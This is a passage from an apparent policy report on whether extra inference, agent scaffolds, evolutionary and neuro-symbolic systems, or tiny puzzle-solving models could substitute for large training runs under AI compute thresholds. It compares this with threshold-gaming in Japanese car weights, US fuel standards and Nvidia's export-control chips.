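| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
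| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The two software tests are harder to interpret because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased software scores by about 25%, so most of the improvement comes before 1 million tokens. All six models were still improving slowly on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

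The scores are somewhat generous because a task counts as solved if any submission was right. A user who doesn't know the answer can't always tell which submission to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

The largest effects were in hacking. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 short hacking exercises, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. About 8% of the exercises needed at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

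Extending an agent's run eventually becomes an inefficient way to use tokens. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on problems with no known best solution, such as making a program run as fast as possible. They compared each agent's progress with the simplest alternative, restarting from scratch many times and keeping the best result. If one batch has ten times as many independent attempts as another, it has a 10 in 11 chance of containing the best attempt overall. The agents did better than this restart baseline at first and worse by the end.

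Dividing the budget can help. On one puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than a single long session, by a margin equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. Ten short sessions did worse than three, presumably because each ran out of tokens before making enough progress.

### Voting and shared mistakes

An **ensemble** combines the answers of several models. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are right:

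10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. With eleven such models the figure rises to 92%, but this takes eleven times the compute of running one. If the models all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. And if each model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five independent models is right just 32% of the time, which is worse than using one model alone.

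Real models fall between these extremes. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed an experiment with 14 combinations of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote of five answers from the same model was right 74.7% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent, the formula above would give about 80%. The comparison is rough because accuracy varied across the 14 combinations, but it suggests that a model often repeats its mistakes when it answers again. Different models could share fewer mistakes, provided they weren't all trained on much the same text.

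### When a team beats one model

Unlike voting, Mixture-of-Agents, the 2024 method in Harned's example, requires models to communicate. They improve on one another's drafts, and a final model combines the results. In 2025, Li, Lin and colleagues introduced an alternative, Self-MoA, which takes all of the drafts from the single best model. It usually scored higher because adding weaker models lowered the quality of the drafts, which hurt the results more than the extra variety helped.

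Both methods use many more tokens than a single answer, so a fair test must give a single model the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of model teams and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one quick answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared or reversed once the single model could answer several times. The teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated answers or matched budgets. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, neither debate between models nor Mixture-of-Agents beat a simple vote that used as many tokens.

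*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a good theoretical reason for this. If every agent starts with the same prompt, discussion cannot add information about the answer. It can only help the agents make better use of what they already have, which a single model can also do by thinking longer. Messages between agents may also lose information. In the paper's experiments, single models matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both used the same number of thinking tokens.

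Teams are more useful when a task divides naturally into parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched compute. On financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the previous ones, every team did worse, by 39% to 70%. (These are relative changes, so a rise from 20% to 36% counts as 80%.)

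Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a test. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in results. The finding is still a problem for anyone who wants to replace one general-purpose model with a group, because the group would have to handle planning tasks as well as tasks that are easy to divide.

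A well-designed team of agents can sometimes beat a single agent that uses more tokens. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a system that evolves a team of agents to repair software. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the system solved 42.7% of the problems in a standard test using 29 million tokens. A single agent solved 37.8% using 40 million tokens when the best of its ten attempts was chosen.

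### Whether the gap closes

These methods can replace a larger training run only if they make a small model perform as well as a large one, not just better than it did before.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested this directly. They gave five inexpensive models up to four times their normal output budget and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, which made one attempt at each task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five overall. Its results, with the best of the methods tried on it for each kind of task, were:

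| Tasks | DeepSeek, one attempt | DeepSeek, extra inference | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Office-style work across several apps (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Extra inference closed about half of the gap in mathematics and almost none of it in the two kinds of agent work. In programming there was no gap, and Opus also scored 99 after Yang and colleagues installed a missing software library. The comparison favours the cheaper model, since Opus could have made extra attempts too. But a fourfold budget is small compared with the 80 or 200 times in Davidson and colleagues' survey, so the experiment doesn't rule out larger gains.

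Small models have outperformed larger ones in some settings. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in a scaffold with several specialised roles, consistently beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. But Pro answered in a single pass, so this again compares a small model with a scaffold to a large model without one.

Studies that give a weaker and a stronger model the same help usually find that both improve. In *EvoMAS*, an evolved team of agents using Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher than a single agent with the same budget. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42.7% of the problems with its evolved team, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet working alone solved 70.4% and used less than a tenth as many tokens.

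AISI's hacking results show the same pattern. One recent model reached a time horizon of about 4 hours with 50 million tokens, while frontier models reached 2 hours with 2.5 million. So a weaker model can outperform the best ones if it gets twenty times as many tokens. But the best models reach 14 hours when they also get 50 million tokens, and AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Similarly, in Starace's experiment, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions than the smaller Claude models did.

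A scaffold can also be too demanding for the model inside it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) has agents try to improve small language models by training them further. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in the Claude Code scaffold, about the same as the 7.5% that the small models score without further training. A stronger model in the same scaffold scored 17.1%.

The best evidence that scaffolds can close the gap comes from Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. They had strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to help it answer questions about what characters in a story know and believe. The best scaffold raised its average score from 49% to 91%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was better at these questions to begin with, gained less.

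Most of the improvement came from moving the reasoning out of the small model and into ordinary code, written with the help of 195 sample questions and their answers. On one of the four tests, the best scaffolds turned the whole task into fixed rules. This approach works well for a narrow task whose structure a programmer can discover in advance. It also requires a strong model to write the scaffold, much as distillation requires a teacher model.

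A scaffold may add some abilities that a small model can't achieve alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models that learned to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size still performed worse than it did. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer narrowed or closed the gap. So a scaffold can provide some of the benefits of a larger model, but a developer who has a larger model may not need the scaffold to get them.

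### Answers a machine can check

Extra attempts help most when a test outside the model can identify a successful one. In the programming part of Yang and colleagues' experiment, each of the five models wrote three programs for every problem. At least one of the three was correct in 457 of 500 cases. Running the programs on each problem's sample inputs and keeping the one that passed the most gave a correct program in 453 cases. When the model judged the programs instead, the number fell to 376, partly because the judging step often failed to return a choice.

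Math problems don't come with sample inputs for testing an answer. One of the models, Qwen3-Next, found the right answer to 38 of the 60 problems but chose it for only 30. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally. With more attempts, the chance that at least one is right keeps rising, but the gains from voting or from using a model to score the answers level off. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found this limit in ten leading models working as general-purpose agents.

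McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a reliable check by running half of their tests with a scaffold that told the model whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models had barely improved on a creative-writing test, where answers can't be automatically marked right or wrong.

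The risk from small models with large inference budgets therefore depends on the type of harm. An agent attacking a computer system can find out within seconds whether the attack worked and try again, but it needs a laboratory to check a plan for making a pathogen. Extra inference is therefore more likely to make up for a smaller training run when the task is hacking than when it is biology.

### Paying for every answer

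Extra inference is a recurring cost, so it gradually uses up whatever the company saved on training. Estimates differ on how much inference it takes to replace a tenfold increase in training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts a model that treats the two as equal, so ten times the inference would be enough. Ord's rule of thumb gives about 27 times. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs was worth at least 100 times the training compute, which implies at most about 32 times the inference for each tenfold increase in training.

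Take 30 as a middling figure, and suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. It saves 9 × 10^25. If the model uses 100 billion parameters on each token and an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, one answer costs

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 10^4 = 2 × 10^15 operations

Using 30 times as much inference compute adds 5.8 × 10^16 operations to each answer, so the extra inference cancels the saving in training compute after about 1.6 billion answers. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would reach that number in 16 days. The larger model would also need more compute per token, but this changes the result very little. The saving would last longer if the company used the extra inference only for difficult questions.

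Prices show the same problem on a smaller scale. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek's best method cost $0.176 per problem at peak rates, while Opus 5.5 cost $0.103 per problem and solved more of them. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, about half as high, its method cost slightly less than Opus 5.5 but still solved fewer problems.

Ord worried about a user with only a few important tasks, who would need far less compute. Ten thousand answers at 30 times the normal compute would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute the company saved on training. At the list prices in Yang and colleagues' study, a run of 50 million tokens costs between $15 and $60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $200 and $1,000 with Opus 5.5, depending on how many of the tokens the model reads and how many it writes. A criminal group could easily afford that for one attack.

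Whether the money would help depends on the model. AISI's hardest hacking exercise in this research, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model AISI tried on it, stopped making progress well before the end, even with up to 100 million tokens.

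## Are neuro-symbolic and evolutionary systems a real way around the rules

A scaffold or a team of agents still has a language model inside it, but some systems give more of the work to other methods. Neuro-symbolic systems leave part of the work to a program that follows exact rules. An evolutionary method makes many variations of something, keeps the best ones and varies those again. If either could do the work of a large language model with much less training compute, a company could use it to stay outside the compute rules.

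Three tests help to show how realistic that is:

- Does the system depend on a large language model that the rules already cover?
- Is it general, or does it work only on tasks that a computer can score automatically?
- Does it improve when its developer adds computing power, data or parameters?

### Proposing and checking

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry. As *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, a symbolic engine first works out everything that follows from the given facts. If the theorem isn't among the results, a language model suggests a point to add to the diagram, and the engine starts deducing again. For example, adding the midpoint of the base helps prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, because the line from the apex to the midpoint splits the triangle into two matching halves. The engine can't add the midpoint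 itself because it only works with points already in the diagram.

The language model learned from 100 million artificial examples. The full system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students. Much of this ability came from the symbolic half. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that a purely symbolic system solved 21 of the problems.

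A later version, AlphaGeometry2, solves 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) attributes the improvement to a better language model based on Google's Gemini architecture, a stronger engine and more artificial examples. But the system still works only on geometry, and its geometry language can express only 88% of the problems in that set.

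AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers much more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof, suggests several next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean tries each suggestion and rejects any that break its rules. A search program continues from the most promising position and goes back to others if that one fails. Lean also checks the finished proof, so the network's mistakes can slow the search but can't produce an invalid proof.

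The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then imitated steps from human-written proofs. Most of its ability came from reinforcement learning on about 80 million problems. The system tried to prove or disprove each one, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

AlphaProof clearly improves with more compute per problem, measured here in time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips:

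| Average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam problems solved (undergraduate contest) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last two rows, AlphaProof keeps training on each hard problem. A Gemini model writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, and the network practises on them until it can prove the original. This blurs the distinction between training and inference that compute thresholds rely on. The compute updates the model's parameters, as training does, but the developer uses it only after someone asks a question.

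At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than the students had.

### A small network with a large training bill

AlphaProof's network has fewer than a tenth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 uses on each token, but training it took a lot of compute. Its pretraining covered about 12 trillion tokens, counting repeats, so by the formula C = 6ND it took at most

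6 × (3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^23 operations

Reinforcement learning took much more, at about 80,000 TPU-days. Translating the 80 million problems into Lean took another 100,000. Google rates the type of chip in Hubert and colleagues' measurements at 918 trillion operations per second. If all of this work ran on such chips at full speed, the total would be

180,000 × 86,400 × (918 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^25 operations

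The real figure is lower because chips are idle part of the time. At half speed it would be about 7 × 10^24 operations, still twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. AlphaProof may well have come close to the European compute threshold for systemic risk. It would fall outside that rule mainly because it does only mathematics.

AlphaProof also depended on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading general-purpose models. Versions of Gemini translated about a million ordinary problems into the 80 million formal ones, wrote the practice variants and guessed the answers to Olympiad problems that required one. People wrote only about 3,500 of the problems used in reinforcement learning in Lean by hand. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training compute, but it is probably above the European threshold. A company without access to such a model would have had far less to train on.

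### Programs that evolve

AlphaEvolve, a third Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and shows it to a language model along with other versions and their scores. The model proposes edits, and the evaluator runs the edited program. Good versions go into the database, where they can be edited further. The database also keeps some variety, since a program that is second best now may lead to a better one later.

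AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969 takes 49. The new method, which AlphaEvolve found by repeatedly editing a standard search program, was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

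Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and faster code cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The faster code does the same arithmetic in less time, so it saves money but doesn't reduce the number of operations that a compute threshold counts.

The search needs no training of its own because it runs entirely at inference time on already trained models, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. It takes thousands of responses from a language model, and testing a single candidate can take up to 100 hours of computing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive method in which the language model designs a search program that then runs on its own.

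AlphaEvolve is therefore a kind of scaffold, and its results depend on the quality of the model inside it. Google used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, the results got worse.

This kind of search doesn't strictly require a covered model, though. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and gained nothing from larger ones, although it needed millions of responses where AlphaEvolve needs thousands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports competitive results on one set of design problems using a single openly available model. A developer could therefore use a model below the thresholds and make up for some of its weakness with more attempts.

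The need for an evaluator is a stricter limit. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, and most office work can't be scored automatically either. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses the system to speed up encryption code, but a human programmer still had to provide the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

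However, an evolutionary search whose score measures something harmful could be as dangerous as MegaSyn, the repurposed drug-discovery tool, even if it could do nothing else.

### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

The best evidence that tiny models can compete with large ones comes from ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle tests. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two or three examples of a grid of coloured squares and the grid it turns into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

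In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters and was not pretrained on general text. Two small networks, one updating slowly and the other quickly, together produce a draft answer, which the system feeds back through them to improve it. HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% and 16.0%.

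ARC Prize, which runs the tests, then tried HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% and 2%. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that the two-speed design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points. Repeatedly revising the draft mattered much more. One round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

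Most of the remaining performance came from training on the worked examples in the test's own puzzles, though not on the answers HRM had to find. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code it learns during training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle until it is retrained.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design in *Less is More*. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then revises the answer. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

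Training TRM for these tests took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the training used at most about 10^21 operations. That is a ten-thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundred-thousandth of the American one.

The thresholds in these laws are based on the number of operations performed, so reusing the same parameters doesn't exempt the extra computation. TRM can run its network more than 300 times on one puzzle, and the formula C = 6ND would badly underestimate its total because it assumes that each parameter is used once per token. A large language model built on the same principle would get no special advantage under these laws from having few parameters.

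TRM has the same basic limitation as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM solves nothing when given the wrong puzzle code. About 11 points of its score come from voting across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. TRM also gives only one answer to each question and can't write text.

It is less clear whether these models improve with size. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers reduced TRM's score on difficult Sudoku puzzles from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network had too little training data. But the Universal Reasoning Model, a successor with twice as many layers and twice as much training, reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

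*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaces TRM's two sets of working values with one, and the resulting model scored 50.0% and 8.3% on the two tests. With four times as many rounds of revision, its score on the Sudoku test rose from 91.2% to 96.7%. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes another successor, which combines the usual transformer layers with a state space model, one of the alternatives that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn discuss. Most of the successors that Glass and colleagues survey are puzzle solvers too.

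Systems built on language models have done better on the same family of tests. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in the 2025 contest, evolves programs and trains a language model on the results. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. The winning competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, about three times TRM's score. In July 2026, Tycho, a system that relies on a general model that handles both images and text, scored 100% on the public demonstration games of the newer ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

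### Evolving an existing model

Evolutionary methods can also change a language model directly, for example by merging it with other models. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) uses a search to find how much of each original model to use in each layer of the merged one. The search tries different mixtures, tests the merged models and varies the best ones. It can also rearrange the layers, so that text passes through part of one model and then part of another.

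*Model Merging* (2026) describes the cost of testing so many candidates as substantial, but it is small compared with training. Suppose two models have 7 billion parameters each and their developers trained each on 2 trillion tokens. Training the two took 1.7 × 10^23 operations. Testing 1,000 mixtures on a million tokens each takes

2 × (7 × 10^9) × (1,000 × 10^6) = 1.4 × 10^19 operations

That is less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a search that uses earlier results to choose the next mixture can need even fewer tests. The merged model may be better than any of the originals, but nearly all of the compute behind it went into training them. The European rule counts that compute, but it is unclear whether California's does.

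Evolution strategies are an alternative to reinforcement learning. The developer makes, say, 30 copies of a model and changes the parameters of each one slightly at random. Each copy attempts the same tasks and receives a reward. The original model then moves toward the changes that did well and away from those that did badly:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + r_Nε_N) / N

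Here N is the number of copies, ε is the random change to each copy, r is that copy's reward relative to the others, and α sets the step size. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to adjust every parameter in models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought impractical. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the results as competitive with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics.

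Evolution strategies use two operations per parameter for each token, just enough to generate an attempt, while reinforcement learning uses about eight. Evolution strategies therefore save compute overall if they need fewer than four times as many tokens. Either way, the developer starts with a pretrained model, and all the compute used to train it counts toward the total. If the pretraining took 2 × 10^26 operations, the model is already above both thresholds, and no change to the later training can bring it below them.

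### Applying the three tests

| System | Depends on a large language model | Range of tasks | Effect of more resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGeometry | No, it has its own specialised model | Plane geometry | A better model, engine and data raised its score |
| AlphaProof | Partly, for its training problems and practice variants | Mathematics written in Lean | Scores rise with training and search |
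| AlphaEvolve | Yes, for every edit | Problems with an automatic score | Better models give better results |
| HRM, TRM and successors | No | Puzzles like those they trained on | More rounds usually help; more layers have mixed results |
| Evolutionary merging | Yes, inherits its abilities from the original models | About as general as the originals | Depends mainly on the originals |
| Evolution strategies | Yes, starts from a pretrained model | General, but training needs a reward | Works on models with billions of parameters |

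None of these systems is both general and independent of a large language model. The puzzle solvers don't use one, but they can do little besides solve puzzles. Merged models are general because the models they combine already were. This is probably because language models become general by training on an enormous range of text, which takes a lot of compute, and neither a proof checker nor an evolutionary search can replace that training.

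However, the language model inside a system doesn't have to be covered. For instance, an evolutionary search built around one of Anthropic's smaller 2026 models might contain no model that California's law covers. But the developer would stay under the threshold by using a capable model with modest training compute, and could do so without the evolutionary search.

AlphaProof is an example of a more distinctive way around the rules, because it was heavily trained but is too narrow for them to cover. This doesn't help a company that sells a general assistant, but it could matter for a specialised system that is good at something dangerous.

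### Why developers build them

Researchers give technical and commercial reasons for building these systems, not regulatory ones. Hubert and colleagues want proofs that are guaranteed to be correct, which language models can't offer when they write ordinary mathematics. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that long written reasoning is expensive, needs good training data and can go wrong at any step. Google chose AlphaEvolve's job-assignment rule over a neural network partly because engineers could understand and fix the rule more easily.

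That silence is weak evidence, since a company is unlikely to say in a research paper that it is trying to avoid a law. Google's position is more informative because it built three of the systems in the table and also trains Gemini. Building a specialised prover or a program that edits code doesn't remove its duties for its largest general models. The timing also suggests that American law wasn't the cause, because Google had introduced all three systems by May 2025, before California enacted SB 53.

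These methods have attracted some commercial interest. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the system as a tool for customers with difficult optimisation problems, such as finding the best arrangement among an enormous number of possibilities. Its selling point is better solutions, which customers would want even without a compute threshold.

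## What thresholds did in cars, chips, banking and employment law

There is little direct evidence of how AI developers respond to compute thresholds, because they seldom mention the law when they explain a design and the first American state law with such a threshold took effect only in January 2026. Thresholds in other industries have a longer record. Economists have measured how carmakers, banks and French employers reacted to theirs, and Nvidia openly redesigned its products in response to US export controls on AI chips.

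### How to measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of firms or products just on the favourable side of a line. Economists measure it by comparing the real distribution with an estimate of the smooth one that would exist without the line. The method comes from research on taxation, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes two kinds of line where it applies. At a kink, the rate changes, as when a government taxes income above a certain amount more heavily. At a notch, the total bill jumps when the line is crossed. Compute thresholds are notches, because a developer has the same European duties for a model just over 10^25 operations as for one far above it.

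Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used the method on Japanese cars, which face an easier fuel-economy target once they reach certain weights. They worked in five steps:

1. They sorted car models into bins 10 kilograms wide and counted the models in each.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bins at the legal lines. The curve shows roughly how many models each bin would contain if the lines made no difference.
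3. At each line, they subtracted the curve's value from the real count to get the excess.
4. The extra models at a line must have come from other bins, which makes the first curve too low there. Ito and Sallee raised the curve until it accounted for every model, recalculated the excess, and repeated this until the result settled.
5. They estimated how much weight the extra models had gained, assuming that each came from the weight class just below the line.

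At 1,520 kilograms, for instance, their figures imply about 389 models, 285 more than the roughly 104 the curve predicts. The excess models had gained 115 kilograms on average.

A cluster at a threshold may reflect people's preference for round numbers rather than avoidance, so researchers also look at the years before the rule and at similar numbers with no legal meaning. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that the size of a cluster can't be used to measure how strongly people respond to a tax unless the researcher assumes something about the underlying distribution. Many firms at a threshold could mean a strong response, or just that many firms would have been close to it anyway. A cluster that moves when the threshold moves is much better evidence that the rule had an effect, but the strength of the response remains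 uncertain for the same reason.

### Cars

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the schedule that applied until 2008, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 had a target of 10.5. Each company had to meet the average target for all the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to a model just below a step made that average easier to meet.

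Ito and Sallee had data on every new model sold from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. Models clustered only in the 10-kilogram bins right at the lines, so carmakers could evidently control weight precisely. When the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new lines. That rules out most other explanations, such as standard parts that happened to produce cars of certain weights.

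In 2009 the government also introduced a subsidy of about $1,000 for buyers of any model that met the new target. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models from before and after this change. Most of the ordinary cars that newly qualified had become both more fuel-efficient and heavier. Most of the newly qualifying kei-cars, a class of very small Japanese cars, had become more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter. Making kei-cars heavier had almost no regulatory benefit, because the target barely changes with weight for cars that light.

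Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and they are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the extra weight leads to about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars and costs society about $1 billion a year.

The American case is better known, but the evidence is weaker. Congress passed the main US fuel-economy law in 1975, and regulators set a lower standard for light trucks, which include pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles. From 1996 to 2004, the standard was 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks. Light trucks rose from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to about half by 2004.

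This looks like a market moving toward the laxer rule, but market share alone can't show how much of the shift the fuel rule caused, because other factors also favored trucks. The United States has had a 25% tariff on imported light trucks since 1964, which protected American manufacturers from foreign competition and made trucks profitable for them to build. Fuel was cheap from the mid-1980s until the early 2000s, so vehicles that used a lot of it still cost little to run. When petrol prices jumped in 2008, buyers turned back toward cars for a while, although the truck standard was still the laxer one. Many families also wanted more room. The tariff and the gap between the standards both lasted for decades, so neither explains the timing of the shift very well.

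Fuel-economy standards changed what American carmakers built. Bento, Gillingham and Roth, in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, estimated that the standards lowered the average vehicle weight and widened the spread. On balance the standards reduced deaths, because the lower average mattered more than the wider spread. The spread would widen if carmakers made cars lighter while trucks stayed heavy, but a wider spread doesn't show how many buyers switched from cars to trucks.

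Small changes to a car can move it into a regulatory category with an easier standard. In 2004, Subaru announced modifications to its Outback sedan and wagon, including more ground clearance, that made them light trucks for regulatory purposes.

American regulators later made the targets depend on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its wheels. Ito and Sallee write that cars had a flat standard before 2011, and that a larger car has a lower target under the new system. They also cite an engineering-based study predicting that carmakers would respond to tighter standards largely by making vehicles bigger.

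### Chips

The export controls of October 7, 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that reached limits on both processing power and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The bandwidth limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so it was restricted.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | The US restricts chips with high processing power and an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
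| November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second |
| March 2023 | Nvidia follows with the H800, a similar version of its newer H100 |
| October 2023 | The US announces new limits that no longer mention interconnect speed |
| November 2023 | The new rule takes effect |

Avoidance doesn't have to be inferred from statistics here, because Export Compliance Daily describes the A800 and H800 as products that Nvidia developed to comply with the controls. Nvidia also had no technical reason to sell a slower version of a chip it already made.

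The slower interconnect hampered training, because a large run divides a model among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers could work around much of this limitation. DeepSeek trained V3, the model whose compute was about a third of the European threshold, on roughly 2,000 H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the interconnect enough to avoid triggering the rule while keeping most of what its customers were paying for.

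The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, responded by changing what it measured. It announced that it was dropping interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and would address circumvention with a second set of measures (BIS, 2023). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the four-part definition of a restricted chip with simpler ones. The new rule covers a chip that exceeds either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on "performance density", which is processing power relative to the chip's area (JD Supra, *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*).

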